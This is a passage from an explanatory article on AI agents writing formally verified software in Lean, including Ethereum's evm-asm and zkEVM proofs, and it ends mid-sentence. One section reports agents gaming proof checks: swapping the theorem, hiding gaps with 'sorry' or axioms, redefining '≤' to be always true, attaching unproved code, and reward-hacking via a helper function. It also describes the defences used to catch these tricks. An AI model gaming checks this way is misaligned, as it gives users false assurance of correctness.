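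Buterin also wrote that Leanstral beats much larger general models on benchmarks. Mistral AI's March 2026 announcement, *Leanstral*, supports this for the open models it tested, but not for the best closed one, Claude Opus 4.6. The test used real contributions to a project that is writing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. Opus scored 39.6 at a cost of $1,650. Leanstral scored 21.9 for $18, and 31.9 for $290 with 16 attempts at each task.

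Mistral AI retired that version on 30 June and replaced it with Leanstral 1.5, which is the same size. The new model scored 28.9 with one attempt and 43.2 with eight. Mistral reported these results itself, and they concern mathematics, so they are only indirect evidence about software.

### How much agents can prove

There is better evidence about software, and it shows rapid progress on small programs. Verina is a benchmark of 189 short tasks, which usually require a model to take a formal specification and write both a function and a Lean proof that the function meets it. In 2025, nine models between them solved 25.4% of these tasks, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026). *P³* (2026) reports that by August 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 59.3% on its own with ordinary Lean tools, and 72.0% when it planned the program and the proof together.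 In a second comparison, the same planning method reached 74.6%.

Planning the program and its proof together helps because some programs are much easier to prove correct than others. But Verina sets no limit on running time, so agents sometimes choose a program that is easy to prove correct but would be far too slow on large inputs. A follow-up task is to speed up such programs while keeping the guarantee that they are correct. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents improved 156 of the 189 Verina programs and proved each new version equivalent to the old one.

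Scores on these benchmarks can also be too low because the benchmarks contain errors. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) examines CLEVER, a set of 161 small Lean tasks. CLEVER's creators had originally found that models could complete only one task from start to finish. Sosso and colleagues ran agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, and the best of them completed 59. Problems the agents reported led the team to conclude that 80 of the 161 official specifications were arguably wrong, and CLEVER's creators accepted all 80 findings. Where the specification was sound, the best agent wrote a program and proved it correct in 92.3% of cases. So for short functions, the specification is now a bigger source of trouble than the proof.

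Real software consists of many connected parts. The benchmark in *VeriSoftBench* (2026) consists of 500 unproved statements from real Lean projects. The code is already written, and AI systems must supply the missing proofs. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *Vero*. They translated 43 existing software projects into Lean, removed the code, and asked agents to rewrite all of it and prove all 2,705 specifications. Each agent had 90 minutes per project.

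| Agent | Projects fully proved, out of 43 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 27 | $2,865 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | $1,983 |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 2 | $928 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | $633 |

The best agent proved 87.3% of the individual specifications at a cost of about $67 per project. This is very cheap compared with the 20 person-years of work that went into seL4, though the projects are much smaller. The other agents may have needed more time, since Claude Opus 4.8 was still writing proofs when its 90 minutes ran out. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released stronger models since the test.

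Two of the 43 projects are smart contracts. One is a version of Ethereum's deposit contract, which takes in the money that validators stake, and the best agent proved all 79 of its specifications. The other is a simple piggy bank with 23 specifications. Every agent proved the same 17 and failed on the other six, whether it had to write the code or was given it.

The 17 easy specifications each concern a single use of the contract, such as the rule that only the owner can smash the piggy bank. The six hard ones concern every state the blockchain could reach through any sequence of transactions. For example, the balance the contract records must always match the money it holds. Proving this requires an invariant, a fact that is true at the start and stays true after every possible transaction. The Fibonacci proof uses the same method, but here the agent has to discover the invariant.

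This weakness matters for Buterin's argument because the Ethereum Foundation's bug-hunting agents also had trouble with sequences of valid steps. The deposit contract suggests that the difficulty isn't inherent in smart contracts, and more time or a newer model might be enough to find the missing invariants. But a high percentage of proved specifications can be misleading, because the unproved ones may be the ones a thief would care about.

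### The Move borrow checker

The clearest example of what an expert can do with AI help also comes from crypto. Move is a programming language for smart contracts on the Sui and Aptos blockchains. Before a Move program can run, a component called the borrow checker looks for references that could point to data that no longer exists. Suppose a program stores a record, keeps a reference to one of its fields, and then overwrites the whole record. The reference may no longer point to anything meaningful, so the checker rejects the program. If the checker missed such a case, an attacker might be able to use it to steal money.

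Nowacki, Blackshear and colleagues (2026) designed a new borrow checker in *Tracking Borrows with Regular Expressions* and proved in Lean that the programs it accepts never use such a reference. The proof and its supporting definitions run to 39,000 lines. According to a presentation by the organisation behind Lean, Ilya Sergey, one of the five authors, finished the work in 27 working days with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The estimate without AI was five to six months, so Claude made the work four to five times as fast.

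Claude repaired broken proofs, copied successful patterns to similar cases and handled routine steps. Sergey still had to supply new proof strategies, and reasoning about calls from one function to another took two days. Sergey is a professor who specializes in this field, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary developer could do the same. The five to six months is an estimate, since nobody repeated the project without AI.

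The proof covers a version of the checker written in Lean. The team compared that version with the production compiler on the compiler's own test programs, which is good evidence that the two agree but isn't a proof. The new design has since replaced the old one in Sui's software.

### Passing the check without doing the job

Buterin wrote that the worst that can happen in the loop is that the agent makes no progress, "or, as my leanstral once did", replaces the statement it was supposed to prove. Replacing the statement is much worse than wasting some electricity without making progress, because it may leave the user with a false sense of security.

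The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may be designed to mislead the user. It groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones. Such a proof can mislead whatever the model's motives, because the loop rewards any change that makes the errors stop, and there are several ways to do that without proving the intended theorem.

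A model can prove a slightly different theorem from the one it was given. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for proving open problems in mathematics, reports that models sometimes added a stronger assumption, weakened the conclusion or proved only a special case, then presented the result as the original theorem. In the signature example, an agent could prove the claim only for lists of equal sum. This would be easy because two such lists have the same checksum, but the proof would not cover any of the attacks that the checksum is meant to stop.

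To catch an agent that changes the theorem it was asked to prove, users can keep a copy of the theorem where the agent can't edit it. The tool comparator takes a trusted file with the theorem and a second file with the agent's proof. It builds the agent's file in a sandbox, because a Lean file can run arbitrary code while Lean processes it. Then it runs the proof through the kernel again and checks that the theorem statements in the two files match. According to Reservoir, the directory of Lean packages, users can also have a second, independently written kernel check the proof, in case Lean's own kernel has a bug. SafeVerify, an older tool, makes a similar comparison. Mistral used a modified version of SafeVerify to train Leanstral 1.5, so the model should not have been rewarded for changing the theorem.

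An AI agent can appear to complete a proof in Lean by leaving a gap or adding an axiom. Lean's `sorry` placeholder lets an author skip a proof and come back to it later. Lean warns about it, but the warning is easy to miss in a large project. The editor can show two blue check marks beside a finished theorem even if it depends on a lemma that contains `sorry`. An agent can also declare an axiom, which is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. If the axiom is false, the agent can use it to prove anything.

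The command `#print axioms` catches both. It lists every unproved assumption that a theorem depends on, directly or indirectly, including any `sorry`. An ordinary proof should depend on at most three standard axioms of Lean's logic, so anything else on the list needs an explanation.

Ye and colleagues ran this check on every proof in their benchmark and rejected 368 results. In most of these, the agent had used a command that runs compiled code and accepts the result without having the kernel check each step. Few seem to have been outright fraud. For example, GPT-5.5 used the command to confirm a fact about each of the 58 characters in an encoding used for Bitcoin addresses. The fact was true, but the proof relied on Lean's whole compiler, which is far larger than the kernel and more likely to contain a mistake.

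An agent can leave the theorem untouched and alter a definition it depends on. Ye and colleagues give the example of redefining "less than or equal to" for decimal numbers so that it is always true. Any specification that uses the symbol then becomes trivial, and no suspicious axiom appears. *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (2026) warns that extra imported files can hide such redefinitions. Its testing system forbids new imports and recompiles the agent's file in a clean folder. Ye and colleagues copy only the agent's permitted sections into a fresh version of the project, then search those sections for suspicious definitions.

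The most ingenious case Ye and colleagues found involved a program for finding the shortest route through a network. Lean lets an author define a function one way for proofs and attach different code for the computer to run. The agent defined its function as whatever answer satisfies the specification, so proving it correct took no work. It then attached an ordinary route-finding algorithm without proving anything about it. The algorithm gave the same answers as the reference program on 20,440 test networks, so testing wouldn't have revealed the trick. The researchers now reject any submission that attaches separate code in this way.

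**An agent can prove a theorem that is true whatever the code does.** This is the hardest problem to catch, because the agent may have followed its instructions exactly. Baxevanis warns about useless proofs of this kind, in which the theorem is trivially true or weaker than what people wanted. Agents write them as fast as useful ones, so he concludes that the check has to be automatic.

A single wrong symbol can make a theorem apply to nothing. If the signature theorem required the base to be equal to zero instead of greater than zero, only empty lists would qualify, because every digit must be smaller than the base and no digit is smaller than zero. Two empty lists can't differ, so no pair of lists would meet the theorem's conditions, and Lean would accept a proof of it for any checksum, or with no checksum.

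Other theorems do constrain the program, but too little. The Lean presentation describes how an AI system rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original. This property is important, but a program that returned every file unchanged would also satisfy it. The new version also passed zlib's test suite, which a program that left files unchanged should fail. The tests and the proof each check something the other doesn't, much as Buterin recommends.

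Training can make the problem worse. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model that received a reward whenever a verifier accepted its program. Some training files happened to contain a helper function that already gave the answer, and the model learned to call it instead of writing the algorithm. The verifier was working correctly, but the specifications didn't rule out calling the helper function.

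Automatic checks can help catch a specification that is too weak. One is to break the program on purpose and see whether the proof still passes. If it does, the theorem doesn't depend on the part that was broken. Another is to test the specification on random examples, including wrong answers that it should reject. Sosso and colleagues recommend such tests and suggest requiring at least one program that provably meets each specification. That would expose the opposite mistake, a specification so strict that no program can satisfy it. In 15 of CLEVER's tasks, the specification used "and" where it needed "if... then". It required the input to be valid and the answer to be correct, which no program can guarantee, when it should have required a correct answer for any valid input.

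Some errors in a specification come to light when a proof fails, but others can go unnoticed because the proof succeeds anyway. Sosso and colleagues found that their agents often proved a program correct against a flawed specification, Claude in 34 tasks and GPT-5.4 in 33. The team found most of the errors only by having agents write their own specifications from the plain-English description and compare them with the official ones.

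This suggests that AI can help to write and check specifications too, at least when someone has clearly described what the program should do. In the CLEVER tasks, agents judged their own specifications defensible up to 98.8% of the time, and the researchers inspected those judgments. AI does much worse when it has to guess the purpose from the code. Mistral had Leanstral 1.5 infer what programs in 57 software projects were supposed to do and then try to prove that they did it. The model reported 47 violated properties, but only 11 pointed to real bugs, five of which were new.

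Ye and colleagues let agents challenge the benchmark by proving that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference code was wrong. This exposed several errors that people had missed. But a specification can be possible to satisfy and still describe the wrong behavior, so the team also had people review all 2,705 specifications.

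## Fast code proved equal to readable code: an Ethereum virtual machine in assembly

The second half of Buterin's argument is about speed. Once an AI agent can prove what its code does, it can write that code in a language that people find almost unreadable, such as assembly, in which each line is one instruction to the processor. Programmers routinely wrote assembly fifty years ago. They gave it up for high-level languages, which make programs somewhat slower but let people write code faster and, more importantly for security, understand each other's code. Buterin argues that developers no longer have to balance speed against clarity, because they can keep two versions of a program, one written for speed and one for readability, with a proof that both always give the same result. A user's computer checks the proof once and then runs only the fast version.

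Buterin's example is evm-asm, an EVM written directly in RISC-V assembly. Hirai started the project and calls the approach "the final form of software development". AI agents write both the assembly and the Lean proofs. In a post on zkSecurity's blog, Hirai describes supervising the agents from his phone at a café in Portugal as they make 200 to 600 changes to the code a day.

### Taking the compiler out

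Developers who want to prove Ethereum's execution in a zkVM usually start with existing Ethereum software in a language such as Rust. A compiler translates it into RISC-V instructions for the zkVM, but the zkVM's cryptographic proof doesn't cover that translation. If the compiler has a bug, or somebody has tampered with it, the proof can be valid for a program that differs from the reviewed source code. The home page of zkSecurity's *evm.asm* gives this as the main reason for working in assembly. The theorem then applies to the exact instructions that the zkVM runs.

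Ethereum's developers worry about compiler mistakes. The Ethereum Foundation's first standard for RISC-V zkVMs requires them to support misaligned memory accesses, which are reads and writes at addresses that don't line up with the size of the data. If a compiler introduces some by accident, the program will be slower but still correct. In the forum thread *Long-term L1 execution layer proposal*, one commenter complained that LLVM, which Rust's compiler uses to generate machine code, has a lot of bugs.

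A small translation step remains even in evm-asm. The project prints its instructions as text, which an ordinary assembler and linker turn into an executable file. This is far simpler than compiling because the assembler doesn't reorganise the program, but zkSecurity checks the printing step with tests rather than a proof.

The other reason for using assembly is speed, which matters more in a zkVM than on an ordinary computer because the zkVM has to produce cryptographic evidence for every instruction it runs. Ethereum's developers want to prove a whole block of transactions within a few seconds. *Proposal*, a forum post about verified EVM software, estimates that doubling the speed of the program that carries out EVM instructions would double the speed of the zkVM. Ordinary tuning can already bring large gains, such as the 42% speedup an intern achieved on one combination of Ethereum software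 and zkVM, according to the minutes *L1-zkEVM breakout #06, July 8, 2026*.

### Adding two numbers

The EVM's addition instruction adds two 256-bit numbers, but the RISC-V processors that zkVMs imitate handle 64 bits at a time. The program in evm-asm therefore cuts each number into four pieces and adds the matching pieces, starting with the lowest. This works like column addition, except that each column can hold 2^64 values instead of ten.

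RISC-V does not record carries, so the program must check afterwards whether the sum of two pieces overflowed. Like the Ethereum guide's example, it tests whether the sum is smaller than one of the numbers added.

The lowest pieces take five instructions: two to load them, one to add them, one to test for a carry and one to store the result. Each later pair takes eight:

1. load the piece of the first number;
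2. load the piece of the second number;
3. add them;
4. test whether that addition produced a carry;
5. add the carry from the previous pair;
6. test whether this second addition produced a carry;
7. combine the two test results, so that the outgoing carry is 1 if either test found one;
8. store the sum.

A final instruction moves the stack pointer, which marks the top of the EVM's stack. That makes 5 + 8 + 8 + 8 + 1 = 30 instructions, or 120 bytes. The outgoing carry can never be 2, because two pieces add up to at most 2^65 − 2. If that sum produces a carry, the remainder is at most 2^64 − 2, so adding the incoming carry of 1 can't produce a second one.

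The sum (2^128 − 1) + 1 shows why the second carry test is necessary. In the first number, the two lower pieces each hold M = 2^64 − 1, the largest value a piece can hold, and the two upper pieces hold 0.

| Pair | Sum of the two pieces | Carry found by first test | After adding the incoming carry | Carry found by second test | Stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | M + 1, which wraps to 0 | 1 | no incoming carry | no test needed | 0 |
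| Second | M + 0 = M | 0 | M + 1, which wraps to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Highest | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the third piece is nonzero, and it stands for 2^128, so the answer is right. Without the second test, the carry out of the second pair would disappear, the third piece would stay at 0, and the program would compute (2^128 − 1) + 1 as 0. Depositing one unit into an account with a balance of 2^128 − 1 would then reduce the balance to zero.

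Random testing would almost certainly miss this error. It occurs only when two pieces add up to exactly 2^64 − 1, which happens once in 2^64 tries for random numbers, and there is also an incoming carry, which happens about half the time. The error can occur in the second and third pairs, so about one random addition in 2^64 would go wrong. The highest pair doesn't matter because the EVM discards any carry beyond 256 bits. At a billion tests a second, finding the first failure would take nearly 600 years on average.

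A tester who thought about carries would deliberately try full pieces and quickly find the bug, but the proof doesn't depend on anyone thinking of that case. To prove the addition correct, the agent must show that the outgoing carry is right for every pair of pieces, with or without an incoming carry. If the second test is missing, that claim is false, so the agent gets stuck on its first attempt.

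The program also shows that verified assembly isn't necessarily the fastest possible. For the highest pair, it computes a carry that nothing uses. Removing the two tests and the step that combines them would leave 27 instructions and the same sum. Buterin wrote that an EVM written directly in RISC-V "should be the fastest implementation you can get", but someone still has to find the fast version. The proof makes it safe to look for one, because the agent can change the code and then prove it correct again.

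### What the theorem states

The theorem about addition is a Hoare triple, which has the form {P} C {Q}. If condition P holds before the code C runs, then condition Q holds afterwards. Write s for the address of the top of the EVM's stack, and x12 for the register (a storage slot inside the processor) that holds the stack pointer. Leaving out some bookkeeping, the triple is:

{x12 = s, a is at address s, b is at address s + 32} `evm_add` {x12 = s + 32, a is at address s, a + b is at address s + 32}

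Each number takes up 32 bytes, so moving the pointer by 32 removes one item from the stack. The sum has replaced b and is now on top. The old a is still in memory, but it is no longer part of the stack.

The readable version of the program is the `a + b` in the second condition, which is Lean's own addition of 256-bit numbers. A reader has to understand that expression and where the numbers are, but can ignore the 30 instructions. They can also ignore the 20 lines of proof that follow, which Hirai calls cryptic. He can read such proofs to some extent but suspects the skill is becoming obsolete.

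The bookkeeping concerns four other registers that the program uses as scratch space. The program overwrites their contents, so anyone who calls it needs to know about them. In Lean, the author joins all these conditions with a symbol from separation logic, a method for reasoning about memory. The symbol means that the conditions concern separate registers and separate stretches of memory, and that everything not in the triple stays unchanged. An agent can therefore prove addition once and reuse the theorem inside a much larger program, without rechecking that addition leaves the rest of the data alone.

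The same approach works for templates that generate code. An early example in zkSecurity's *evm.asm* is a Lean function that generates programs for multiplying by a fixed number, using only additions and doublings. To multiply by 5, the program adds the number once, doubles it twice and adds it again. A single theorem covers the programs for every multiplier up to a chosen size, so the agent doesn't have to write a new proof for 6 or 7.

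### Counting steps to set prices

In April the project's triples had no time limit. By late November each one included a number N and a guarantee that the program finishes within N steps. For the EVM instruction AND, which compares two numbers bit by bit, N is 17, because the program uses four instructions for each of the four pieces and one to move the stack pointer. When programs run one after another, the limit for the whole sequence is the sum of their limits.

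zkSecurity suggests two uses for the limit. A zkVM can handle only so many steps in one proof, and developers would know in advance whether a program fits. The limit could also help to set gas prices. If the EVM charges too little for an instruction that takes a lot of work, an attacker can cheaply fill blocks with it and slow the whole network down. Buterin calls resistance to such attacks a property whose importance Ethereum learned through painful experience, and one that is easy to state formally.

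Ethereum's developers currently rely on measurement. The minutes *L1-zkEVM breakout #03, April 8, 2026* describe a plan to use measured proving times in proposals for new gas prices. Unlike a measurement, the proved limit also covers inputs that nobody has tried.

The number of steps is only a rough guide to the work of proving a program, since some steps may be harder to prove than others. In August one developer proposed a standard that would express this work as a single number. According to *L1-zkEVM breakout #07, August 12, 2026*, a colleague replied that the resources needed for proving may not grow in proportion to the size of the job. Oshitani, in *Measuring Per-Opcode Proving Time*, timed individual EVM instructions on several graphics processors, partly to find out whether step counts are a fair substitute for proving time. zkSecurity describes its own limit as the main input to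 a pricing model, which leaves room to correct for such differences.

### The same method for a smart contract

Evm-asm has inspired a similar project for programs that run on the EVM. In *evm-smith*, leonardoalt had AI write a contract in raw EVM instructions, again without a compiler. The contract is a version of WETH, which lets people exchange ether, Ethereum's currency, for tokens of equal value. A complete Lean proof shows that it stays solvent even under re-entrancy, the flaw behind the DAO theft. Every agent in Ye and colleagues' benchmark failed to prove this kind of statement about the piggy bank. But the WETH contract is only 86 bytes long, and most contracts have more complicated properties to prove.

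In *Provably safe EVM optimizations that compilers won't do*, leonardoalt describes several changes that save gas. For example, the original code looked up the sender's address once and kept a copy on the stack. Each copy or move costs 3 gas, whereas looking up the address again costs 2. Switching to a second lookup and dropping an instruction that was no longer needed cut one version from 77 bytes to 74. For each change, a theorem shows that the new code is equivalent to the old, so the solvency proof applies to the new code automatically.

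This suggests refining Buterin's scheme so that a contract could have three versions: one for people to read, one that is easiest to prove things about, and one to run.

### Compilers that come with a proof

Writing assembly removes the need to trust a compiler. So does proving the compiler correct, because anything proved about the source code then also holds for the machine code. Hirai considered several verified compilers before settling on assembly.

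The best-known verified compiler is CompCert, for the programming language C. Hirai thinks using a verified compiler would work, though researchers have found bugs at the edges of what CompCert's proof covers. He objects to the speed of the compiled code. CompCert's developers report that its code runs at least twice as fast as unoptimised code from GCC, a standard C compiler, but about 10% slower than GCC's code at the first level of optimisation, 15% slower at the second and 20% slower at the third. That would be acceptable for many programs, but Hirai considers it a blocker for people trying to prove an Ethereum block in seconds.

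C also makes the proofs harder. Its standard leaves the result of some operations undefined, such as a signed number growing too large, and a compiler may then do anything. Hirai says most of the effort in verifying C goes into showing that none of these situations arises. RISC-V has only values in registers and memory, which makes it much simpler to reason about. The proofs are also easier because the agents write the assembly themselves, which spares them what Hirai calls the detective work of figuring out how a compiler's output is supposed to work.

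CakeML is a verified compiler for Standard ML, a language that manages memory automatically. The compiled program occasionally has to stop and clear out data it no longer uses, and a zkVM would have to prove those steps too.

Rust has plenty of verification tools, but it had no finished language specification when Hirai wrote. In practice, a Rust program means whatever the compiler translates it into. The compiler is itself written in Rust, so this definition is circular, and the only way to avoid that is to look at the machine code.

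Jasmin and bedrock2 are smaller languages that already have verified compilers for RISC-V. Jasmin is mainly for cryptography, though Hirai thinks somebody could perhaps adapt it to the EVM. Bedrock2 is more general, and its makers verify software and hardware together. Evm-asm borrows much of its method of reasoning about programs from bedrock2. Hirai still preferred to have agents write the assembly directly, because code that is fast on a processor isn't necessarily fast in a zkVM. His agents were developing a sophisticated division algorithm at the time, but he expected it to become unnecessary once zkVMs could accept hints. The program could then receive the answer from outside and check it with a multiplication. He also wanted to be free to change the zkVMs, for example by giving them more registers.

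Hirai calls this the "final form" because every language and compiler can be rebuilt inside Lean, as a function that produces assembly along with a proof. That is true, but if a verified compiler counts as a special case of assembly plus Lean, people can accept the claim and still disagree about whether anyone should write assembly.

*Proposal* argues that they shouldn't, because Ethereum would lose years of work on making its existing software reliable and fast. Compilers like Rust's contain many optimisations that evm-asm would have to reinvent. Few people can maintain assembly or read a formal language. Ethereum might also end up with one or two EVM implementations where it now has many, so a single mistake could affect the whole network.

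They would rather make the Rust compiler produce a proof, each time it runs, that the machine code matches the source code. This is easier than proving that the compiler is always right, because each proof covers only one program. Developers could keep the Ethereum software they have. But the plan was at an early stage. It would begin by replacing LLVM with CompCert, which has fewer optimisations, so at first it would have the speed problem that Hirai wanted to avoid.

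Buterin addresses a version of the worry about diversity in his essay. He accepts that Ethereum could end up with ten provably equivalent EVM implementations that share a fatal flaw, one that lets a thief take ether from any address. He considers this much less likely than such a flaw in one of today's implementations. That seems right for mistakes in the fast code, since the proofs would catch them. But the proofs would not catch mistakes in the readable version, and would ensure that every implementation reproduced them. Avoiding those mistakes depends on how good the readable version is and how many people have checked it, which is a weak point of evm-asm.

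### How far evm-asm has got

According to zkSecurity's *evm.asm* (2026), the project's code repository dates from 6 February 2026. In early April the project had proofs for 15 EVM instructions, and by 19 April zkSecurity listed 24, including multiplication and division. On 10 June a developer named Derek reported 110 (*L1-zkEVM breakout #05, June 10, 2026*).

The increase from 24 to 110 is probably smaller than it looks. The EVM has 16 nearly identical instructions for copying a stack item and another 16 for swapping two items. The April list counted each group as one, while the project's newer list of 149 entries counts all 32 separately. By that method, the April total would have been 54.

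At the meeting on 8 April, Derek said that the team had verified 24 of 55 "opcodes", or basic machine instructions. These were RISC-V instructions, not EVM instructions. The team was checking its own description of the processor against the official one.

That check matters because every theorem in evm-asm depends on rules for what each RISC-V instruction does, and AI wrote those rules. RISC-V has two instructions for testing whether one number is less than another. One treats the numbers as signed, so anything from 2^63 upwards counts as negative, and the other treats them as unsigned. If the rules had mixed the two up, an agent would have used the wrong one in its carry tests, Lean would have accepted the proof, and the addition would have failed for many large numbers on a real machine.

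The project page is inconsistent about whether this danger remains. Near the top, zkSecurity warns that nobody has validated the rules against the official RISC-V specification, but further down it describes proofs that do so. The official specification is written in Sail, a language for describing processors, and the project now includes a fixed version of it translated into Lean. For each type of instruction, the team proves that if its own model and the official one start in matching states, they still match after carrying out the instruction.

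The description of the proofs is current, but the warning is worded as it was in early April, when connecting to the Sail model was still on the to-do list. zkSecurity has since marked the import of the model as finished. The page doesn't show how many of the 55 instructions the proofs now cover. The connection to Sail is also useful beyond this project, since the Ethereum Foundation reports that another team has verified the core of a zkVM against the same specification. If the program and the zkVM both match one description of RISC-V, they should also fit each other. Buterin thinks the worst bugs tend to be where two systems meet, because people find it too hard to reason about both at once.

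The warning also states that there has been no systematic testing, but the project now runs its code on an emulator of the Zisk zkVM and has a set-up for Ethereum's official test cases. The statement that nobody has validated the EVM side is still largely correct, as is the advice, in capital letters, not to use the project for anything of value.

### The missing parts

In April, Derek hoped to have a working implementation by the summer so the team could measure its performance. The code then had about 1,000 RISC-V instructions. A complete EVM needs far more because it also has to charge gas and keep track of what the program is doing. By late November, 91 EVM instructions worked in a small interpreter, which reads and carries out a contract's instructions one at a time. The team had proved the interpreter's own code for 13 of the 91.

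Executing instructions is also only part of checking a block. The finished program should take a block of transactions and the parts of Ethereum's records that the block touches, and produce a fingerprint of the updated records. This requires decoding transactions, extracting signatures, working out addresses and looking up accounts. The project has code for many of these jobs but has not proved any of it correct. The team compares the code's output with that of the official Python version of Ethereum's rules on sample inputs, and zkSecurity describes it as "tested code with prose specs, not proved code". Mistakes here could do at least as much harm as mistakes in addition, because this code would help determine who sent a transaction and what they own.

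zkSecurity also states that the whole project contains no `sorry` and no added axioms. This is true, but it can give the wrong impression, because the block-checking code is stored as plain text with no theorem attached. Lean has nothing to complain about if nobody has claimed anything.

A trusted readable version is also missing, at least for block checking. The team translated Ethereum's rules into Lean, but zkSecurity calls the translation untrusted and says using it to show agreement with the official rules would be circular. If the translation had a mistake, a proof based on it would not rule out the same mistake in the assembly.

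zkSecurity has therefore asked outsiders for a specification. For each input, it should give the set of outputs that are acceptable, because existing programs disagree about malformed data. On every official test case the set must contain only the expected answer. For any other input, however strange, it must at least include the answer of the official Python version. One candidate might eventually come from a description of the EVM in Sail, which a developer demonstrated at the July meeting and hoped to bring into line with Ethereum's official rules.

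### The turn towards Pancake

By late November zkSecurity had written at the top of the project page that the verified compiler for a language called Pancake "looks promising". The team is therefore reconsidering its whole approach, and the final system may not use any of the evm-asm code.

Pancake is meant for low-level software that must run in little memory. It uses the lower part of the CakeML compiler, so it comes with a proof that compiling preserves a program's meaning. Unlike CakeML, it has no automatic memory management, according to CakeML's *The Pancake Project*, so it avoids the extra work that put Hirai off CakeML. Pancake programs should also be easier to read than assembly.

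Pancake's main purpose, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Pancake Systems Language*, is writing verified device drivers, the programs that let an operating system control hardware. Its compiler is still under development. Only in February 2026 did it gain function inlining, a basic optimisation that saves the time spent jumping between parts of a program, and improving the speed of compiled code is still on the research agenda. It isn't yet clear whether Pancake will be fast enough for people who found CompCert too slow, and zkSecurity's notice gives no speed figures.

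If the team does switch, it will give up the most striking part of Hirai's proposal, which was to do without a compiler. Buterin's more general point would still hold, because a verified compiler is another way to get fast code that provably matches readable code. The agents would also no longer have to prove each routine at the level of single processor instructions. But the team would still need the missing specification, because a Pancake program that checks Ethereum blocks has to be verified against a trustworthy statement of Ethereum's rules, just as an assembly program does.

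## Proving Ethereum's zero-knowledge, consensus and contract software

STARKs are a very good fit for Buterin's criterion that the goal be much simpler than the code. An accepted proof means that program P turns input x into output y, unless somebody has broken the hash function. That guarantee takes one sentence to state, while Ethereum's rules take many pages. Few people understand all of the polynomials, error-correcting codes and trees of hashes in the code.

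Buterin's statement leaves out the possibility that a forger succeeds by chance. A theorem about a STARK also has to bound the probability of this.

### How unlikely a forgery has to be

In a STARK, the prover writes out the computation as a large table of numbers and encodes it so that a single false step causes errors throughout the encoded version. The verifier checks a few random places in that version. The soundness error is the probability that all of those places look right even though the proof is false, so that the verifier accepts it.

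Suppose each check misses a forgery half the time. All of 100 independent checks then miss it with probability 1/2^100, which cryptographers call 100 bits of security. In practice a hash of the prover's own data chooses the places, so that anyone can check the same proof later. This lets a forger practise in private, changing the forgery slightly each time until the hash picks harmless places. At a billion billion attempts a second, the average time to success would be:

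- two weeks at 80 bits;
- 40,000 years at 100 bits;
- 11 trillion years at 128 bits.

Many STARK systems relied on unproved conjectures about how often a check misses a forgery. In *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, Kadianakis (2025), of the Ethereum Foundation, wrote that researchers had recently disproved some of these conjectures, so a system advertised as having 100 bits of security might have only 80. In the example above, that would happen if each check missed a forgery 57% of the time instead of 50%. Getting back to 100 bits would take 125 checks, and the extra data would make the proof larger. The foundation therefore wants developers to count only the bits they can prove, and it also limits proof size.

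### Three theorems that have to fit together

In a zkEVM, P is the program that checks Ethereum's blocks. The goal is that if the verifier accepts a proof, the block follows Ethereum's rules. This takes three theorems:

1. For the proof system: if the verifier accepts, then the prover has a table of numbers that satisfies certain equations, called constraints, except with a tiny probability.
2. For the constraints: any table that satisfies them records a correct run of a RISC-V program.
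3. For the program: any correct run of it accepts only blocks that follow Ethereum's rules.

The theorems are useful together only if they match exactly. The proof system must enforce the same constraints that the second theorem covers. The second and third theorems must use the same description of RISC-V, and the program that the verifier identifies by its hash must be the one somebody proved correct.

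The Ethereum Foundation's Verified zkEVM project has a track for each theorem. Its budget is $20 million, according to the foundation's *Formal Verification and the $20M zkEVM Initiative*. The project pays outside teams through grants and is due to run until the end of 2026.

### The proof system

The project's main library for proof systems is ArkLib, written in Lean. It depends on the VCV-io library, which represents an attacker as a program that can query an oracle. The oracle stands in for the hash function and gives a random answer to each new query and the same answer to a repeated one. This makes it possible to count an attacker's attempts and prove a limit on the chance of success. For example, if each attempt works with probability 1/2^128, an attacker who makes 2^60 attempts succeeds with probability at most 1/2^68.

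Reservoir's *ArkLib* lists the protocols the library covers, with their error bounds and known limitations. The protocols include FRI, the part of many STARKs that carries out the random checks, and components of a newer alternative called STIR. But a STARK also needs a theorem that joins such parts. According to *Isabelle/STARK* (2026), ArkLib's development targets in August 2026 still included FRI, the hash trees that fix the prover's table, and the use of a hash to choose the checks.

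*Isabelle/STARK* formalizes a STARK in the proof assistant Isabelle. It covers the case where the statement is fixed in advance and the attacker queries the hash function with an ordinary computer. A quantum computer could query the function in other ways, which matters because Ethereum wants STARKs partly for their resistance to quantum attacks.

AI has also proved a central part of the theory. In Math Inc.'s *Certifying the FRI protocol*, an AI system called Gauss built a security proof for FRI, with concrete error bounds, from basic facts about matrices. Gauss wrote the theorem statements as well as the proofs, so people need to read those statements with particular care.

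A theorem about a protocol doesn't cover the Rust code that implements it. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes one way to verify that code. The pipeline translates production Rust code into Lean, and two AI provers, Aristotle and Aleph, prove that the translated code matches mathematical definitions from ArkLib and a related library, though users still have to trust the translation.

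The same project is working on the software that Ethereum plans to use to combine many quantum-resistant signatures into one short proof. This software includes a small virtual machine called leanVM. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) reports that on 3 November the main version of leanVM's Lean formalization had a theorem about the core protocol, and that further work was in changes the team had not yet merged.

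### How a missing equation makes 2 + 2 = 5

Mistakes in the constraints are dangerous because an honest prover may never reveal them. SP1, a zkVM made by the company Succinct, splits 64-bit numbers into four 16-bit pieces and does its arithmetic modulo the prime p = 2,130,706,433. Whenever a number reaches p, it starts again from zero. A simplified constraint for adding two pieces, a and b, would be:

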